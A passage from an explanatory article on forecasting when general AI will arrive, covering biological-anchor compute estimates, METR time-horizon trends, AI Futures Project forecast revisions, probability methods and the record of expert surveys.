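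If general AI would certainly kill everyone, the two sides disagree completely. On Thomas's view, all 70 failures still count, because at a high hazard rate we would very probably have died out by now. On the view that the record is worthless, forecasters must return to what they believed in 1956. For intermediate cases, the following table shows how the shadow affects the forecaster who began with equal probabilities for hazard rates of 10% and 1%. It assumes for the sake of argument that the shadow is real, so survival itself is not evidence.

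| Chance that people survive the arrival | Share of survivors with no arrival in 70 years, at 10% a year | Share at 1% a year | Chance of general AI in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.06% | 49% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 91% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 99% | 12.7% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 37% |

Even a 10% chance of surviving general AI leaves the forecast almost unchanged. At a hazard rate of 10% a year, so many worlds would have general AI by now that their survivors would still greatly outnumber the people on worlds without it. The shadow changes the forecast substantially only for someone nearly certain that general AI would kill everybody. Thomas's answer is 9.6% in every row.

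The same reasoning applies to past warnings of disaster. The online essay *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* points out that people can notice a false prediction of doom only if they survive it. On Thomas's view, surviving many such predictions is still a reason to put less trust in the people who make them, although it is little evidence for or against a new warning based on different grounds.

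The prior also affects how much the dispute matters to a forecast. Under Laplace's rule, discarding all 70 failures would raise the ten-year chance from 12% to 91%. With Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300, the ten-year chance would rise from 2.6% to 3.2%.

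## What do forecasters use in place of a base rate?

Because general AI has no precedent, most forecasters extrapolate trends in something they can measure many times, such as the computing power used to train AI systems or the length of the tasks those systems complete. They also have to estimate the level at which general AI would exist, which nobody knows.

If the measured quantity doubles at a steady rate, the time until it reaches the threshold is

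D × log₂(threshold / current level),

where D is the doubling time. If the true doubling time is twice the forecaster's estimate, the wait is twice as long. A mistake about the threshold usually does less damage, because the threshold is inside the logarithm. Setting it ten times too low leaves out only 3.3 doublings.

### Computing power and the brain

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report for Open Philanthropy, applied this method to transformative AI (roughly, AI that could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%). She estimated how much computation training such a system would take with 2020 algorithms, and then when a developer could afford that much. Nobody had trained such a system, so she took her starting points from biology.

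Most of her estimates use the formula

training compute = F × H × KP^α.

F is the number of arithmetic operations the system performs per second of experience. Cotra put the human brain at about 10¹⁵ operations per second and allowed the AI system ten times as many. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a neural network, and the constants K and α are used to calculate from P how many examples the network has to learn from. H is the number of seconds of experience each example takes.

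H was her biggest source of uncertainty. A system that predicts the next word gets feedback within about a second, while one that learns to manage long projects might not get useful feedback for months. If a system needs about 10¹⁴ examples and each takes nine hours, training takes about 3 × 10³⁴ operations.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | About 1,000 times what a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
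| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after about half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation by animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
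| None of these | More than evolution used | – | 10% |

The evolution anchor multiplies three rough guesses: 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each performing 10⁴ operations per second, as a tiny worm might, for 10¹⁶ seconds. If Earth was unusually lucky that intelligence evolved, repeating the process from the start could take far more computation.

Cotra also took past failures into account. Her anchors gave some probability to amounts of compute that companies could already afford, yet no company had built transformative AI. She therefore gave almost no probability to anything below 10²³ operations, about what it took to train the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of larger amounts by less and less, up to 10²⁷. The lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability and the short-horizon network about 10%. The others lost less than 5% because they had put little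 probability on such small amounts.

### How the estimate has aged

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median moved to about 2040, from what she recalled as about 2050 in her original report two years earlier. Her main reasons were that AI had progressed surprisingly fast, that she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, and that she thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough.

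Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes most of the error in the original date to the growth rate. Cotra expected effective compute, which combines the amount of computation and the efficiency of algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI later measured 10.7-fold growth. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the measured figure was 200%. For that estimate she relied mainly on the same image-recognition result that Davidson used, and she said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

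The forecast depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. In 2020 the gap between GPT-3 and the medium-horizon threshold was a factor of about 10¹¹. Growth of 3.6-fold a year closes it in 20 years, and growth of 10.7-fold closes it in 11. Cotra's median was later because she did not hold all her growth rates constant. The choice of anchor mattered less than critics had expected. According to Astral Codex Ten, dropping every anchor except the medium-horizon network barely changes the result, because the very high and very low ones roughly cancel out.

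Davidson's later version of the model gives a date of 2030 when run with the measured growth rates. This is close to what many forecasters now expect, but that agreement doesn't show that the thresholds were right. At 10.7-fold growth, the largest training run of 2026 would be equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁹ operations with 2020 algorithms. That is above the median of the lifetime anchor but a factor of 20 below the next lowest median, so developers have tested only the anchor Cotra considered least likely.

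Astral Codex Ten also treats the short-horizon anchor as ruled out because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds. This seems to confuse the length of a task with the length of experience needed for feedback in training. The short-horizon hypothesis requires that a system trained on short examples can learn to do long tasks, which might still be true.

Yudkowsky had distrusted the anchors from the start and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* is more sympathetic, accepting most of the specific criticisms but valuing the method for setting limits. For example, Cotra thought there was about a 90% chance that the amount of computation evolution used, or less, would be enough. Someone who agrees can treat the date when that much computation becomes affordable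 as a likely latest date, without believing that AI development will resemble evolution.

### Time horizons

Many forecasters now extrapolate what AI systems can do instead of the compute that goes into them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives the same tasks to people and AI systems and measures each task's difficulty by how long people take. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon is shorter, because systems are more reliable on short tasks.

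METR first estimated in 2025 that horizons doubled about every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a more recent doubling time of about four months. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, which METR described in May 2026 as the longest its tasks could measure reliably. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so reaching a horizon of one work-year takes log₂(2,000/16), or about seven doublings.

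The next table also includes a threshold of three work-years and the same thresholds at 80% success. The 80% rows start at four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* takes that figure, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, from METR's chart.

| Threshold | Success rate | Start | Doublings | Wait if horizons double every 4 months | Wait if they double every 7 months |
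|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-year | 50% | 16 hours | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| Three work-years | 50% | 16 hours | 8.6 | 34 months | 60 months |
| One work-year | 80% | 4 hours | 9.0 | 36 months | 63 months |
| Three work-years | 80% | 4 hours | 10.6 | 42 months | 74 months |

Tripling the threshold adds only six months if the doubling time is four months. Lengthening the doubling time to seven months adds between 21 and 32 months.

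METR published new measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best systems can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If that pace continued from 40 hours, systems would be able to complete tasks that take a person a work-year 20 months later, in the summer of 2028.

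### The AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts several milestones based partly on METR's data. An "automated coder" is AI that the leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI that the company would keep over human researchers, even a team of the world's best. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is stricter than the usual definition of general AI, which only has to match a human.

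| Forecast | Milestone | Median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | Two new measures, which gave similar dates |
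| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 for all the forecasters | Evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic |

In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, the second change alone brings his forecast date for the automated coder forward by about six months.

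In August the AI Futures Project added company revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, and the project's members assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

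With a threshold of 32, the figure from the project's full model, the wait would be 25 months. The wait depends more on the current uplift. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April 2026, which would shorten it to 13 months, while Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would lengthen it to 44. Even the current uplift may be hard to measure.

Kokotajlo took the agreement between coding uplift, revenue and time horizons as a reason for more confidence. The three are not fully independent, however, because the same few people guessed the inputs for all of them and then used those inputs in a shared model of how fast AI develops. Project members said they had tried not to look at the results when choosing the inputs, but might still have been subconsciously biased, and that Lifland had already seen results from a simplified uplift model.

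Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a study in which METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these estimates to calculate that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

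All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Such a system would also count as general AI, so their forecasts imply at least that high a chance of general AI between 2027 and 2036. Davidson's central prior gives 2.6% for the same period.

Lifland and colleagues reached these dates in several ways. Extrapolating employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028, and extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated gave late 2027. They also filtered their existing model's simulated futures to those that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. But METR's estimate was among the 4% of outcomes the model considered least likely, so the remaining simulations may match it for the wrong reasons. Adding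 one more condition, a speedup of 1.2 in May, made the forecast later. The forecasters say their analysis of what went wrong is still preliminary.

The evidence behind the revision also has weaknesses. According to Infobae, Anthropic removed most of the material that METR considered most useful from the published study, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. METR warned that Anthropic's capabilities index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam writes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

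Other forecasters drew different conclusions from the study. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, revised his forecast only slightly. He points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

### Nobody has crossed the threshold

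Forecasters using any of these methods still lack a precedent when they turn a measurement into an arrival date. METR can count the systems that have passed a one-hour time horizon and see what they could do, but no system has passed one work-year. Nobody has therefore observed whether such a system can do virtually any cognitive task or only long programming tasks. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it doesn't know what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

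Extrapolating revenue has the same problem. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from about $20 billion a year in revenue for the leading AI companies, growing 4.1-fold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031. But the project concedes that nobody knows how much revenue would indicate AGI, and a threshold of $10 trillion would make the date about 20 months earlier.

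Errors of this size are tolerable on a logarithmic scale, but the forecast can still be wrong if the measured quantity leaves out something that general AI needs. Suppose systems could do programming jobs of any length but couldn't tell which research questions were worth asking. Their measured horizon could pass ten years without general AI arriving. General AI might also arrive while the measured horizon is still a few months, because people rarely do a year of work without breaking it into parts.

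Coding uplift avoids some of this difficulty when the milestone is an automated coder. Such a system has to do all the coding, so its uplift should be large, and the AI Futures Project considers the uplift threshold much less uncertain than the one for time horizons. But a forecaster has to guess more when a milestone is further from what the quantity measures, and general AI is further from coding than an automated coder is.

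### Does the curve keep its shape?

A constant doubling time is also an assumption. The seven doublings from 16 hours to one work-year take 28 months if each takes four months. If the first still takes four months but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total falls to 21 months. If each takes 10% longer, it rises to 38.

The trend in time horizons could speed up or slow down. A system that can do any task a person can, however long, has no finite horizon, so the trend might have to speed up at some point to reach general AI. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. But the trend could also slow down, because companies may be unable to keep increasing compute at the present rate. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated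 a doubling time of 170 days and got about four years until systems could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability, but expressed little confidence in the result for both reasons.

We can't settle the matter from the data yet, because the longest tasks are the hardest to measure. Timing people on a six-month task costs six months of their wages, so evaluators have few such tasks and often have to estimate how long they would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that measurement is becoming more difficult. They add longer and more open-ended tasks, which should help, but a horizon is less certain when it is based on estimated rather than observed times.

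### Tests and real work

Computers can usually check automatically whether code runs or a calculation is correct, so developers can train AI systems on millions of such tasks. Work that depends on judgment is harder to check. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon measured on checkable tasks may therefore be a poor guide to the rest of what general AI has to do. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) limits its claim to easily checked work, but it also predicts faster progress in 2026 than its author had previously expected, because of what such systems could do.

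Naam compares the benchmarks with figures from inside AI companies. On real research tasks, he finds an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for faulty tools and impossible tasks. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon increased much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

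A fixed gap would push back the forecast date without changing the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month pace. METR had expected some gap, since an expert who knows a project well can often do a task much faster than the skilled outsiders who set METR's times. A growing gap is a stronger objection, because real abilities would then double more slowly than benchmark results.

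Whether the gap is growing depends partly on the success rate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of those tasks without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting a standard S-shaped curve to the two figures for each month gives these estimates:

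| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | 19 months |

At a 50% success rate, the length of the tasks agents could complete in real work at OpenAI was growing almost as fast as on METR's benchmark. At an 80% success rate, it was hardly growing, which agrees with Naam. The agents got much better at long tasks but remained unreliable at short ones. If both trends continued, agents would be able to complete tasks one work-year long in about four years at 50% success and 20 years at 80%.

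Both dates are very rough because each curve passes through only two points and the 80% estimates lie outside the range of the data. The figures also come from OpenAI, and researchers may give agents different kinds of task as the agents improve. But the dates show why a forecast of time horizons means little without a success rate. The rate needed depends on the work, since an employee who failed at half of all two-hour tasks would not keep most jobs for long, while a mathematician who solved half of a set of year-long problems would be extraordinary.

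### Multiplying steps

Forecasters can also split the arrival of general AI into steps and multiply their probabilities. This is correct if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

A forecaster might estimate the chance of general AI by the end of 2036 by multiplying the probabilities of seven required steps: companies keep paying for larger training runs, they can get enough chips and electricity, systems keep improving on checkable tasks, this improvement extends to judgment, systems learn to work on one job for months, they cost no more than people, and no war or law stops the research. The result is 8% if each step has a 70% chance and 32% if each has an 85% chance. Being slightly too pessimistic about every step therefore reduces the estimate by a factor of about four, even though 70% may look generous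 for any one step.

Ignoring dependence can have an equally large effect. Suppose a forecaster is unsure whether general AI is easy or hard, and thinks both equally likely. If it is easy, each step has a 95% chance. If it is hard, each has a 45% chance. The average for any single step is 70%, and multiplying seven of those gives 8% again. But the correct answer is

0.5 × 0.95⁷ + 0.5 × 0.45⁷ ≈ 35%.

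Each success makes it more likely that the problem is easy, so the chance that the next step succeeds goes up. After the first step succeeds, the chance for the second rises from 70% to 79%, and after two successes, the chance for the third is 86%. Real steps are often connected like this. For example, companies are more likely to keep paying for large training runs if earlier ones have produced useful systems.

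A list of steps can also leave out alternative routes. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky argued in the debate over Cotra's report that general AI would arrive before the 2050s, either because existing methods would succeed quickly or because researchers would find them too slow and invent better ones. A forecaster who lists the continued success of existing methods as a necessary step gives the second route no probability, which makes the estimate too low. Forgetting a step that is necessary makes the estimate too high.

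The AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much, so they need at least one more adjustment, for the chance that someone does. Someone who thinks the assumption has a 70% chance of holding, and that a slowdown would rule out top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, should lower the project's range from 35–65% to about 25–46%.

### Combining a weak prior with a trend

A forecaster can start from Davidson's prior and adjust it for these trends. The 2.6% chance of general AI in the next ten years equals odds of about 1 to 37. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies these odds by how many times more likely the observed progress would be if general AI were going to arrive in that time than if it were not. A factor of 10 raises the chance to 21%, and a factor of 100 raises it to 73%. The factor is another judgment, because there are no past cases from which to calculate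 it. A forecaster who starts from the compute version of Davidson's prior also has to avoid counting the growth in compute twice.

Forecasters can also combine two distributions for the arrival date. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, an online discussion of David Roodman's review of Cotra's report, includes the standard rule for combining normal distributions. The combined mean is the average of the two means, weighted by one divided by each distribution's variance, so the more precise distribution counts for more.

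Suppose a trend model gives a median of four years until general AI, give or take a factor of two, while the prior gives 369 years, give or take a factor of ten. (Both uncertainties are one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale.) Combining them with the rule gives a median of about six years and less than a 0.1% chance that the wait will exceed 50 years. That is much too confident for someone who doubts that the trend measures progress towards general AI. The rule treats both sources as imperfect measurements of the same quantity and does not allow for one of them being irrelevant.

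A mixture handles that doubt better. The forecaster assigns a probability to the trend model being broadly right and gives the remaining weight to the prior. The trend model in the example gives a 91% chance of general AI within ten years. With equal weights, the mixture gives about a 47% chance within ten years and a 44% chance that it takes more than 50. The result depends heavily on the weights, but the forecaster has to state how far they trust the trend.

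The AI Futures forecasters make similar adjustments by intuition. In August, Brendan Halstead lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, to allow for things the model had left out. He would have got roughly the same result by giving a ninth of the weight to a prior that gave it almost no chance of arriving by then. Lifland had made a larger adjustment to an earlier model, moving his median for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and in August he still thought the later date looked more accurate. By November he expected AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027.

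## What do experts and forecasting panels say, and how accurate have they been?

In recent surveys and panels, the date by which general AI has an even chance of existing ranges from about 2030 to 2098. Differing definitions explain part of that range, but some groups with stricter definitions give earlier dates, and a small change in wording can move a group's answer by decades. In shorter-range forecasts that can already be checked, forecasters have usually underestimated what AI systems could do, but this is weaker evidence about the arrival of general AI than it may seem.

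### The latest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, runs a regular panel on AI. Its 339 experts include AI scientists, economists and people from industry and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, generalists with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

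The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers its panel gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

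The panel's 50% chance of arrival by 2050 assumes that general AI arrives before 2100, a condition people often omit when they quote the year. The panel put the chance of arrival before 2100 at 80%, so the overall chance of arrival by 2050 is about 40%. If we draw a straight line between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. The chance of arrival by 2039 is 20%, so the chance for 2027 to 2036 must be somewhat lower, but it is still several times Davidson's 2.6%. Multiplying medians is only approximate, because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other.

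AI Impacts published the other large survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but collected the responses in December 2024. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. The respondents gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably contains too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at those venues.

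Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. In 2020, its forecasters' median for AGI was about 50 years away. The 80,000 Hours review of AGI timelines reported that, in December 2024, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. In the same month, Metaculus forecasters and AI Impacts' respondents gave medians 11 years apart.

Smaller groups give earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who registered forecasts in 2025 gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

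| Forecasters | When asked | Event | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | 2050, given arrival before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, given arrival before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
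| AI Impacts, researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| Metaculus forecasters | December 2024 | AI passes four tests, including one of robotics | 2031 |
| AI Futures Project, survey participants | 2025 | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |

The 103 researchers in the October 2026 Cybernews survey seem closer to the early dates, although they were not asked for probabilities. Besides the 22.3% who thought AGI already existed, Playtech reports that 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Together, these groups make up 66% of the sample. Yet 52.4% said that reaching AGI requires a fundamental discovery. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of the sample must belong to both groups. Perhaps they expect the discovery soon, or answered each question without thinking about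 the other.

### Do definitions explain the disagreement?

Definitions do not explain these differences, because AI Impacts uses a stricter definition than the Forecasting Research Institute but gives an earlier date. AI Impacts' definition covers every task, including physical ones. A system could meet the institute's definition even if it were useless at physical work, failed at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation and cost five times as much as a person. Nearly any machine that met AI Impacts' definition would also meet the institute's, so the institute's date should be the earlier one. AI Impacts' date is 2042, while the institute's is 2050 with the condition and about 2057 without it.

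The institute's question requires both that AGI exist and that a majority of the panel agree that it does. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks experts will argue until 2045 about whether it has arrived should answer 2045. Researchers already disagree about whether AGI has arrived, so that delay could be long, though it seems unlikely to account for 15 years.

The conditions attached to a forecast can matter as much as how the event is defined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely AI progress was to accelerate enough to fit six years of advances, like those from 2018 to 2024, into two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters gave 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Most of the gap between the groups might therefore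 come from disagreement about how likely those scenarios are.

Even with the same definitions and conditions, forecasters disagree about what will happen. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. A survey with few company researchers will therefore tend to give later dates, and one whose participants volunteer because they follow AI forecasting will probably give earlier ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a different bias, that people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about what the field can achieve.

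Experts disagree widely even within one carefully chosen panel. On whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the institute's experts gave a probability of at least 81% and another quarter gave no more than 30%. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in all the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts, so a single expert's stated uncertainty accounts for only about half of the total. If the two parts are equal, the typical difference between two randomly chosen experts is about 1.4 times the standard deviation of either one's own forecast.

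### Small changes in the question

AI Impacts assigned its questions at random, so differences between respondents cannot explain the 56-year gap between the forecasts for "every task" and "every occupation". The gap also affects short-range forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those figures puts the chance at nearly 30% by the end of 2036. Researchers asked about occupations did not reach 10% until 2037. Two equally careful readers of the survey could therefore take from it estimates for the same date, one about three times as high as the other.

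The second random division is by question format. Some respondents are given a probability, such as 50%, and asked for the year by which the milestone will have that chance of being feasible. Others are given a year and asked for the probability. AI Impacts calls these the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years framings. Someone with settled beliefs would answer both consistently, so a person who says "50% by 2045" should say 50% if asked about 2045. In AI Impacts' surveys, people given years have tended to make later forecasts than people given probabilities. One possible reason is that a date 20 years away and a probability of 20% both feel cautious, although a 50% chance within 20 years implies much faster progress than a 20% chance over the same period.

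AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and averages the curves from both groups, which were asked in different ways. The published median is the date at which the average curve crosses 50%, so it may not match any respondent's own forecast.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the 2023 data and also combines the answers about tasks with those about occupations. It gives a 20% chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and recommends quoting those two dates instead of a median. This is a fairer summary than the year 2047, which journalists quote far more often than 2116. But averaging the answers doesn't show which question the researchers understood better, and if one question led them to think more carefully, the average mixes a good forecast with a poor one.

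The researchers' answers are hard to reconcile in other ways too. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz points to the 10% chance they gave that AI will be vastly better than humans two years after it can do every task better than they can. He thinks it would be vastly better at once. That goes a little too far, since a machine could be only slightly better than people at everything. But such machines would also be better than people at improving machines, and two years is a long time for them to do so. The 10% figure therefore suggests that many respondents had not pictured what being better than humans at every task involves.

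The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its description of one result. It had said its panel gave a 23% chance to a scenario of "rapid progress" by 2030, but the question had asked what share of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. Someone could answer 23% because they were certain that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid", or because they saw a 23% chance that all of them would. Readers pointed out the difference, and the institute reworded both its report and its post, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

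### Sixty years of predictions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined how typical this was in a 2012 study, which found 95 predictions since 1950 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third placed it roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and recent predictions closely resembled the ones that had already failed.

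Sceptics still use this result against surveys. In Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres argues that expert polls on AI lack a good track record, and the article adds that a 2012 study found experts no more accurate than the public. The article's claim overstates what Armstrong and Sotala could measure, because many of the predicted dates in their collection were still in the future. They compared how the predictions were distributed, and two groups' distributions can be similar even when one group is better informed.

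AI Impacts later re-examined the same collection and did find differences between groups. People who worked on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, which suggests that optimists are more likely to enter that field or to publish a date. In a 2016 review of the early decades for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found that excitement had peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerated it. A few famous predictions, such as Simon's, had come to represent a field whose members held a wider range of views.

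More recent surveys also break the pattern of a date that is always 20 years away. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report a survey that they carried out in 2012 and 2013, in which experts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a conditional median at the end of that range 13 years later. AI Impacts' date for machines doing every task has moved much closer, as Portfolio recounts:

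| Year of survey | Even chance of machines doing every task | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

If researchers had always put the milestone 45 years ahead, the 2024 date would have been 2069. Their answers respond to developments in AI, and most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT appeared. The date for occupations also moved earlier, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024.

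That movement reflects both well and badly on the researchers. Well-judged forecasts should be as likely to move later as earlier, because a forecaster who can tell that the next revision will be to an earlier date should make it now. All three revisions in the table went the same way. This would happen one time in four with unbiased forecasts, and different people answered each time, so it is only weak evidence that earlier respondents were too slow.

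### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see whether argument would bring experts and good forecasters closer to agreement on threats to humanity. The tournament had 80 experts, 89 superforecasters and 172 questions (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The experts included specialists in AI, biology, nuclear war, climate and extinction risks in general.

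*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) explains that the tournament lasted four months and had four stages. Participants forecast first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's arguments. Many questions would not resolve for decades, so the institute also rewarded people for writing explanations that others found persuasive.

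Months of discussion barely changed the main disagreement between AI experts and superforecasters. The experts gave a median probability of about 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the figure that IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) still quotes. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, about an eighth as high.

They did not disagree because superforecasters thought AGI impossible. The tournament asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and Hadshar gives these medians:

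| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27–32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12–15 people) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts (5 people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

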